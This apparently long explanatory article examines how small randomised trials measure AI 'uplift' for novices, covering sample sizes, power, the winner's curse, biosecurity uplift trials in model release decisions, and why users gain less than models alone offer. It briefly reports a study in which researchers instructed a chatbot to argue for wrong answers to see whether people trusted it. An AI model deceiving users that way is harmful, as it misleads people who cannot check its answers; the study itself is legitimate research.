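Some non-experts have jobs much closer to the task than others. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a UK-based derivatives trading company, that tested whether this matters. One of the three groups was the company's web analysts, who regularly write investing articles for its website. Fortune (2026) describes the other two as marketing specialists, who work in related functions but don't usually write such articles, and technology specialists, whose work is unrelated to them. The researchers randomly assigned who could use a custom AI tool, and everyone first planned an article and then wrote it.

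Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades on a five-point scale. The outsiders' grades are for work done with AI:

| Group | People | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

The analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned about equally well. In writing, the marketing specialists did about as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about half a point lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call this a "GenAI wall", a point beyond which AI can do little more to narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders.

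The half-point gap with AI doesn't establish a wall, though, because Rand gives no grades for outsiders who worked without it. The developers scored 3.4 with AI. If they would have scored 2.4 without it, AI removed most of their disadvantage, but if they would have scored 3.4 anyway, it did nothing for their writing. The gap alone therefore can't show whether AI stopped helping or the developers simply started further behind.

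Like the coding result at BCG, the finding that marketers matched the analysts may not rule out a sizeable gap. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 and half of each group had AI, the 95% interval for the difference between 13 marketers and six analysts would extend about 0.7 points either way. That is more than the half-point gap that counts as a wall for the developers, so the marketers could have been as far behind the analysts as the developers were without the study detecting it.

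In the BCG study, consultants reached 86% of the specialists' score on the coding task, where they were given a plan to carry out. They did worst on the prediction task, where they had to come up with an approach themselves, although the scoring exaggerates that gap. BCG reports that people who pasted in the whole prediction problem, without breaking it up or clarifying the goal, were likely to get a misleading answer. These results do not fit the researchers' conclusion, according to Rand, that AI is more useful for conceiving ideas than for carrying them out.

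Vendraminelli's team offers another explanation, which fits both trials better. AI helps outsiders most when a task follows rules that someone could write down, and least when success depends on judgment about the particular situation. An outline for an investing article and a script that merges two files both follow templates. Making an article clear and persuasive, or deciding what it means for a football match to be predictable, requires that kind of judgment. However, both explanations came after the results, and two trials with different tasks and models can't settle which is right.

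### Similarity to experts is not expert quality

In a much larger experiment, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (2026), Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues asked 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University to recommend ways of promoting the university's merchandise shop. They randomly assigned whole classes to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, raised grades by 0.86 points from a baseline of 2.09 on a five-point scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), states that AI helped the students "close an expertise gap".

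The study can't support that statement because it has no expert score to compare with the students' scores. Twenty master's students graded the work. Three experts (a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an experienced alumnus) gave recommendations in interviews, which the researchers wrote down. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar each student's text was to the experts' texts, and found that ChatGPT made the students' answers more similar.

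An answer's similarity to an expert's doesn't show whether it is worse, as good or better. In this study, similarity may partly reflect convention, since the graders tended to mark down answers that strayed from the usual solutions. Students with ChatGPT averaged about 2.95 out of 5, but it is unknown whether the professor would have scored 3 or 5. The researchers could have found out by mixing the three experts' recommendations in with the students' answers before grading, though three experts would have given only a rough idea of the gap.

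### Specialists can use AI too

The data scientists at BCG and the experts in the biology trial worked without AI. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the comparison. Unaided specialists are the right benchmark for a biosecurity analyst who wants to know whether a novice with AI can now do what previously took a trained person. An employer choosing between a novice and a specialist needs to know how they compare when both use AI, because both will have it at work.

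In the forecasting example, the office workers scored 41 alone and 58 with the chatbot, while the data scientists scored 78 without it. The chatbot seems to cut the gap from 37 points to 20. If it also raised the data scientists' score from 78 to 90, the gap with both groups assisted would be 32 points, only 5 fewer than without AI.

At BCG, ChatGPT raised coding scores by 51 points among consultants who could already code and by 55 points among those who had never coded, so the data scientists would probably have gained as well. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of written biology tasks, biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though chance could explain both gains. But the experienced programmers in METR's earlier trial became slower with AI, so specialists don't always benefit.

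Specialists are also better at judging when to distrust the model, an advantage that may not show up in a score on a single task. A data scientist may catch a faulty analysis from a chatbot. After the BCG experiment, consultants who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 points more confident than the control group that GPT-4 could solve four problems that it could not. BCG recommends giving generalists easy access to an expert and regularly reviewing their work, so the firm still has to pay for some of the specialist's time.

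Researchers often leave this comparison out because specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, and testing them both with and without AI takes twice as many. Many expert scores also come from benchmarks, whose makers forbid AI because they want to compare people with models. A baseline without AI stays usable for years because it doesn't go out of date with every new model, as a baseline with AI does.

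The IG Group experiment chose at random which of its specialists got AI, but it had only twelve specialists. A more convincing study could be done with about 50 people in each group. It would have an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 points or more if scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and assisted non-experts really were as good as assisted specialists.

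## What can a study of ten people or two teams show?

Many studies of non-experts have far fewer than 50 people in each group. Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory compared five novices who had AI with five who did not, and Anthropic compared one team of four with AI to one team of four without it. In both studies the group with AI did better, but small samples can mislead, and assigning AI to whole teams adds another problem.

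### Ten novices and one plasmid

The Los Alamos volunteers were employees with no hands-on biology experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes their three-day task. They had to put a plasmid into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (the substance the body turns into insulin), and prepare a sample. The researchers then checked the sample for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass.

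The AI group could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone and had two attempts, with an observer watching for safety. A specialist gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck.

| Outcome | Control group (5) | AI group (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
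| Finished, and the sample contained proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

The paper's text contradicts itself on the second row. It says that one additional control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but then gives the total as three of five. Three is correct, because the individual results show that two control participants succeeded on their second attempt.

However, the mass spectrometer detected no proinsulin in the sample from one of those two, or in the sample from one person in the AI group who had finished at the first attempt. The paper defines success as detecting proinsulin, and by that definition the AI group's first-attempt lead shrinks from 3–1 to 2–1.

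Even a 3–1 lead for the AI group is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have finished first time in either group. There are 210 ways to pick four finishers from ten people. In 50 of them, three finishers are in the AI group, and in another 5 all four are. The one-sided P value is therefore 55/210, or 0.26, so chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about one time in four. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 16 points in the control group's favour to 73 points in the AI group's favour.

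The other two rows are even weaker evidence. Seven finishers can't divide evenly between two groups, so one group has to lead, and by chance alone it will be the AI group half the time. The P value for 4–3 is therefore exactly 0.5, as it is for 3–2.

With five people per group, a result has to be very lopsided to reach the usual 0.05 threshold:

| AI group | Control group | One-sided P | Two-sided P |
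|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The second attempts are also hard to interpret because their results partly reflect the specialist's guidance. Two control participants apparently began their second attempt on day two, since the paper lists no first-day result for them. Both people in the AI group who tried again repeated the first day.

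### How many people would be enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI tripled the first-attempt success rate from 20% to 60%, a study with five people per group would have only a 14% chance of getting one of the three significant results in the table, so about six in seven such studies would find no significant difference.

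For two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The significance threshold determines z₁, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, and the desired power determines z₂, which is 1.28 for 90%. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual results vary by chance. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

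For the completion rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned their laboratory trial, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, the calculation is:

- Threshold and power: (1.645 + 1.28)² = 8.56
- Chance variation: 0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596 = 0.393
- Squared difference: 0.216² = 0.0467
- People per group: 8.56 × 0.393 / 0.0467 = just over 72, which rounds up to 73 people

A slightly more exact version, which uses the average of the two success rates for the significance threshold, gives 75. That is the number they planned for. The same version gives these sample sizes for other success rates:

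| Success rates | Source of the rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | First attempts at Los Alamos | 24 |
| 18.8% and 40.4% | Plan for the laboratory trial | 75 |
| 12% and 27% | Median forecasts for that trial | 118 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | A doubling of the control group's actual rate | 349 |

If the forecasters had been right about both rates, the trial would have had only about a three in four chance of detecting the difference. The control group's actual completion rate was 6.6%, lower than forecast. At that rate, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (AI raising completion to about 12%) and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (AI raising it to about 17%).

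The required sample size therefore depends heavily on how many people succeed without AI, which researchers rarely know in advance. A pilot study can help, but one with five people per group gives only a rough estimate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. A researcher who assumed the Los Alamos first-attempt rates were the true rates would recruit 24 people per group, but would need 106 per group if the true rates were 40% and 60%.

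### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

In the example with true rates of 20% and 60%, the real difference is 40 points. With five people per group, a difference is significant only if it is at least 80 points, such as four successes to none or five to one. Every study that finds a significant benefit will therefore report an effect at least twice as large as the real one. The average effect reported in those studies is 84 points.

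Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even when researchers are careful and honest, because in small studies only unusually large differences reach statistical significance. With 50 people per group, almost every study of the same effect would be significant, so the significant results would average close to 40 points.

The curse gets worse when researchers publish their striking results and shelve the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals did. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. In the forecasting example, that would be a gain of 6 to 8 points, far less than the 17 that the office workers gained.

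The Los Alamos researchers published a result that was not statistically significant, and they say the study was too small for significance. But readers can still overestimate the effect if they remember only the 3–1 result, the largest of the three gaps in the first table.

### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 with eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to Claude. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they wrote themselves, and finally with the robot acting by itself.

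The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

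The hint probably made the gap between the teams smaller, since the control team might otherwise have stayed stuck for longer. But the control team had also lost a tool that its members used every day at work, and all four said how strange that felt. The gap might have been smaller if the control team had never relied on Claude, because its members might have coped better without it. Anthropic acknowledges this, but nobody can say which effect was larger.

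The teams also affected each other. They worked in the same room, and a miscalculation by the Claude team sent its robot towards the control team's table. An organiser stopped the robot in time, but Anthropic reports that the control team's morale suffered.

### Why eight people count as two results

The result fits Anthropic's conclusion that the experiment "demonstrated substantial AI uplift in robotics", but two teams aren't enough to demonstrate it. Even if Claude made no difference, one team would have finished first, perhaps because one of its members happened to read the right web page. Random assignment would have given Claude to that team half the time, so the P value is 0.5, however large the gap between the teams.

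Having four people in each team does not solve this. The experiment still produced two results rather than eight, because chance events affect the whole team. When the control team gave up on the easiest connection method, for example, all four members lost the morning.

If researchers average the scores within each team, the standard error of the difference between conditions is:

√[2 × (T² + P² / m) / k]

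Here T is the standard deviation between teams that comes from shared causes, such as a good plan or a wrong turn. P is the standard deviation between individuals, m is the number of people in a team, and k is the number of teams in each condition. Suppose the office workers in the forecasting example work in teams, with T at 10 points and P at 20:

| Teams in each condition | People in each team | People in total | Standard error |
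|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 points |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 14.4 points |
| 10 | 4 | 80 | 6.3 points |

Larger teams average out individual differences but not the causes that team members share, so 80 people in twenty teams give a far better estimate than 200 people in two. A study with one team in each condition can't estimate T, so its researchers can't tell how large a gap chance would produce.

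With two teams in each condition, chance alone would make every team with AI beat every team without it one time in six. With three teams in each condition, this would happen one time in 20, and with four, one time in 70. A study of teams therefore needs at least six teams to reach a one-sided P value of 0.05, and with six it does so only if every team with AI beats every team without it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers choose the unit of random assignment to match the way participants influence one another. Participants at Los Alamos worked in isolation, so each person counted separately.

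The same limit applies to Anthropic's analysis of what the teams said during the day. The control team expressed confusion twice as often as the other team and asked 44% more questions. Although the recordings are long, they come from only two conversations, so one talkative or inquisitive person could account for much of the difference.

Project Fetch is better evidence for the more modest claim that four people with little robotics experience can, with Claude's help, get a robot to find and approach a ball within a day. One success is enough to show that this is possible. Similarly, the control participant at Los Alamos who succeeded on the first try shows that a novice can do the task with only the internet and no chatbot.

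### Should a small study test a hypothesis at all?

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers argue that seeking statistical power is a mistake in this field because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They therefore prefer a detailed record of each stage to a single test of uplift. They add that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer about uplift.

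*Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, recommends a stricter P value threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because false results in a young field can set bad precedents. It would relax the threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends reporting exact P values with effect sizes, and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

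A stricter significance threshold reduces the share of positive findings that are wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, of which only 10 are true, and their studies have 80% power. At a threshold of 0.05, they would confirm 8 true claims and about 4.5 false ones on average, so more than a third of their positive findings would be wrong. At 0.005, with enough extra participants to keep the power at 80%, only about one positive finding in 20 would be wrong. With the 14% power of a ten-person study and a threshold of 0.05, about three quarters would be wrong.

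The argument is weaker if most of the claims are true to begin with. Few people would be surprised that AI helps a novice with some technical task. The uncertainty is mostly about how much it helps.

No ten-person study could meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 with a two-sided test, because the P value would be 0.008 even if all five people in one group succeeded and all five in the other failed. Using the same test and threshold would raise the laboratory trial's planned group size from 75 to 147 people, and the group size implied by the forecasts from 118 to 231.

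The Los Alamos researchers are right that participants vary a great deal, but this is a reason to use a statistical test, because without one readers can easily mistake that variation for an effect of AI. Their results "are consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", as they write, but also with no uplift and with a small amount of harm.

Their argument is stronger when it concerns explanations, because a P value, however small, would not have shown why people failed. The guidelines also recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether such observations can replace a test. Observations can't establish that AI raises the success rate, but they may be enough to show that a particular instruction confuses people.

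A strict threshold also makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, which matters when the question is about safety. In a trial with 75 people per group and true success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, moving from a one-sided test at 0.05 to a two-sided test at 0.005 would cut the power from 90% to 54%. If the task were a proxy for making a weapon, the trial would miss a doubling of success almost half the time. A strict threshold makes sense for someone announcing that AI has an effect, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should look at the top of the confidence interval, because it shows how large an effect the trial has failed to rule out.

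### What small studies do well

Small studies are useful for finding the steps where many people fail. At Los Alamos, participants failed nine times across both groups and both attempts. Eight failures came on the second day, when participants had to pick a colony of bacteria, grow it to the right density and switch on protein production. Everyone who got through the second day also got through the third. Anyone designing a larger trial of this procedure would know to record the second day in detail.

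A small study can reveal common problems. If a problem affects a share q of people, the chance of seeing it at least once among n people is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A problem that affects 40% of people will appear among five participants 92% of the time. One that affects 5% of people will appear only 23% of the time, so a small study that finds no problems does not show that the procedure has none.

By the same formula, an event with a probability of 1% has only a 63% chance of appearing among 100 people, and it takes about 300 people to raise that to 95%. This casts doubt on a rule of thumb from the Los Alamos researchers, who suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have about 100 people so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. The chance that someone gives up also differs from the chance that AI helps them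 succeed.

Small studies are also a cheap way to find problems with the set-up before starting a large trial that might last eight weeks. The Los Alamos researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. Most found it distracting and went back to reading. It also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve these problems, although its long answers slowed people down.

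Project Fetch also produced leads for further study. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as a controller that took instructions in plain English. Once it had a video connection, the team without Claude took less time to write a program to steer the robot, but its program showed the operator occasional still images instead of live video. Two teams are enough to raise the possibility that AI tends to make teams more ambitious and less focused, which a larger study could test.

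The pilot's task also proved too easy, because most of the control group eventually finished it. The Los Alamos researchers recommend making future tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, so that people without AI struggle to work out what is wrong. That would separate the groups more clearly, but it could also bias the comparison. Choosing obstacles because people need AI to diagnose them almost guarantees that a study will find uplift, and the result may be a poor guide to ordinary laboratory work.

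A more promising suggestion of theirs is to run a few large laboratory studies to find out which steps AI helps with, and then turn those steps into quick tests for each new model. Repeating the laboratory studies for every model would take too long.

### Small trials in release decisions

AI developers have only weeks to decide whether to release a model, so their own trials tend to be small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials with older models.

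Anthropic describes its trial in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
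|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. It released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It released Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

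The groups were too small for the trial to establish whether the ratio for Opus 4 was above or below the 2.8 threshold. If one of the nine control participants had scored 23 points lower, the ratio would have passed 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

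This trial could not have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect scores in the AI group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, could not have been met either if it means the plain difference in scores, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision on Opus 4 that the company called "precautionary and provisional". The trial supports caution because it did not rule out a ratio above the threshold.

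The decision on Sonnet 4 relies more heavily on the same data, because Anthropic used a small trial as evidence that the model is safe enough for lighter protections. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the interval for Sonnet 4's ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.5 and stays below the threshold. If they are standard errors, it extends above 5. The participants had also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic also relied on expert testing and automated evaluations, which found Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4 on several of the relevant tasks.

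Developers have continued to run such trials. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, lists two, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. But the trials may now matter less for decisions about novices, because a developer that already assumes its model can help novices is unlikely to change what it does after another ten-person trial. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, so it kept the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes a similar arrangement, in which the public gets Fable with strong safeguards and vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos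 for biomedical research.

Anthropic says the September model falls short of the threshold of replacing rare experts, and trials with highly trained people can be even smaller. According to *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026), a blog post about an Anthropic trial from June, the company recruited six biologists with doctorates and paired each with an expert in language models. Some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and the others were general microbiologists. If there were three pairs of each kind, the one-sided P value would have been no lower than 0.05 even if every specialist pair had outscored every other pair. Anthropic also could not have assigned the biologists' specialisms at random, so any gap could have come from other differences between the people.

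## Why does a model alone often outscore the person using it?

Anthropic's decision to pair each biologist with an expert in language models makes sense if ordinary users get less from a model than it can offer. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, they often did. Novices with AI scored far above the control group, but on two of these four tests the models scored much higher still when the researchers simply gave them the questions:

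| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

On the molecular biology test, the novices would have scored almost twice as high if they had pasted every question into the right model and copied out its reply, but they didn't know which model that was.

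### The best model and the average person

Zhang and colleagues give 0.492 and 0.605 as examples of the best model scoring highest, so these are probably single models' scores. The novices' scores are averages, and comparing the best of several models with the average person favours the models.

One reason is luck, when the model score reported is the highest of several. If five models each have a 40% chance of answering any question correctly and take a 40-question test, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The highest score would average about 49%, although no model's true accuracy is above 40%. This assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. The highest score among ten novices would be inflated in the same way.

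The other reason is that the best model is picked in hindsight. Some models are better than others, but only someone with the answer key can tell which one did best on a particular test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored twice the average. Picking the best model on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half would remove most of this bias.

The models' average score is also a biased baseline. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. This lowered the average, but a user could have switched to a model that answered.

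Luck would explain perhaps 9 of the 24 points on the molecular biology test, and real differences between the models could explain some of the rest. The novices probably did miss some of the available help, but less than the table suggests.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices outscored even the best model, is less certain. Their score of 0.278 is consistent with five correct answers out of 18, and with two fewer they would have scored below the model. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 53%. Some participants also found the questions posted online, and participants had up to four hours, the web and several models to consult, while each model answered a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but 18 questions are too few to establish this.

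### Why it is hard to improve on a good model

There is still a reason to expect people to add more when the model is weak. Suppose Ana puts a set of questions to a chatbot. Let m be the share that the chatbot answers correctly, a the share of those right answers that she keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. Then:

Ana's score = m × a + (1 − m) × c

She beats the chatbot only if she gains more by correcting its errors than she loses by rejecting its right answers, which means:

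c / (1 − a) > m / (1 − m)

Suppose Ana rejects 5% of the chatbot's correct answers. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, she has to correct more than 45% of its errors to score higher than it would alone. If it is right only 20% of the time, correcting a little over 1% is enough. A fairly careful person can therefore lower the score of a strong model and raise that of a weak one.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the accuracy of 650 online workers chatting with a model to the model's accuracy alone on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. The two models' accuracy differed by 25 percentage points when they worked alone but only 5 to 9 when people used them, so a company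 choosing between them on benchmark scores would overestimate what its staff would gain from the better one.

### Facts that never reach the model

The formula treats the chatbot's accuracy as fixed, but that accuracy depends on what the user types. A benchmark gives the model the full question. In *ChatBench*, users passed on the question almost word for word and submitted the model's answer in only 34% of conversations.

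Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the user still submitted a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Users had often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. Some may have wanted only a formula and then miscalculated. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o also classified the conversations, but in most of them it probably never gave the right answer.

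Users can also steer a model to an answer it doesn't find alone. When users correctly answered questions that GPT-4o alone almost always got wrong, GPT-4o had given them the correct answer in about half of the conversations.

Medical advice provides the clearest measurement of how much help can get lost. Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Chance decided whether they used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), gives these results:

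| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They scored at least 60 points lower on naming the condition than the models did alone, which left them with no advantage over a search engine.

The loss was smaller for choosing an action, about 12 points, partly because the models themselves often chose wrongly. Even if every participant had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten choices would have been wrong.

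User error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. One participant mentioned an hour of severe stomach pains but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand. If the estimate comes from those, the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

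Two participants with the same headache scenario described it slightly differently to GPT-4o and got very different advice. The first reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The second added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room. A layperson who doesn't know that a sudden onset can mean a brain haemorrhage has no particular reason to mention how quickly the headache started.

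Whether this counts as user error is debatable. A doctor hearing the first description would have asked when the headache started, and Bean argues that chatbots should ask too. OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version, and that it has retired the model used in the trial. More questions should recover some of the missing facts, but finding out how many would take another trial.

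The scenarios were also invented. A Stanford researcher suggested to the newspaper that someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one. But the participants had the important facts in writing, whereas real patients have to notice their own symptoms first, so the trial could also have understated the problem.

Chang and colleagues had a second model play the user, which could spare developers such expensive trials. The simulated user did much better than real people because it didn't make their mistakes. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and people's accuracy on each question rose from about 0.4 to between 0.63 and 0.65. The trained simulator may help developers decide which questions to test on people, but it can't replace those trials.

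### Right answers rejected, wrong answers believed

In 36% of failed conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one. The biology novices had many opportunities to make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe.

Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation, because participants weren't randomly assigned to defer. They may have deferred most when all the models agreed, which probably happened more often on easy questions.

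Novices lack the knowledge to check a model's answers, so they can miss the right one even when the model gives it. In the medical trial, the chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and participants struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

People also believe wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 tricky questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they soon learned whether to trust the chatbot. They followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong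 one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

The 48% figure doesn't estimate how often people accept an ordinary chatbot's errors, because an ordinary chatbot makes mistakes by accident and doesn't set out to defend them. People also couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one until someone showed them the answers, which is the more useful finding. Much technical work offers no such feedback. For example, an office worker may not learn for a year whether a sales forecast was good.

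A chatbot can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the advice was usually wrong by design, so it wasn't sensible to rely on it. People with access to it still became less willing to suspend judgment. A novice who would otherwise have asked a colleague may instead confidently hand in a wrong answer.

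When everyone consults the same model, they can all make the same mistake. In a small pilot, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, every team with AI chose a wrong answer in three of 18 emergency scenarios, while teams without it gave varied and generally more accurate answers. The teams with AI talked less and often left the decision to the tool. An average score doesn't show whether people made the same mistakes, which matters to any organisation that relies on one person to catch another's error.

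People can still score higher with a model than alone. In *ChatBench*, some participants answered each question alone before consulting a model. They then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets 50 out of 100 questions right alone would gain 27 and lose 5, for a score of 72.

In practical work, people can also fail when carrying out the advice, a step that written benchmarks don't test. In the laboratory trial, most of the people in the AI group who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed.

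### Does knowing the subject help?

A 2024 trial with 50 physicians suggests that missing knowledge does not cause all of these losses, because specialists also get less than the model has to offer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without AI. The physicians presumably knew which symptoms mattered, so they more likely lost the model's help by rejecting good suggestions or by not asking for them.

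Medical students fared very differently in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Those with AI diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students may have known enough to describe a case properly but not enough to be attached to their own diagnosis. This is a guess based on two trials with different cases, models and marking schemes. To test it, researchers would need to give members of the public, students and physicians the same cases and model.

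### Which users gain most?

Several trials have each compared how much different kinds of users gain from AI. These trials assigned access to AI at random, but usually didn't randomize users' skill at using it.

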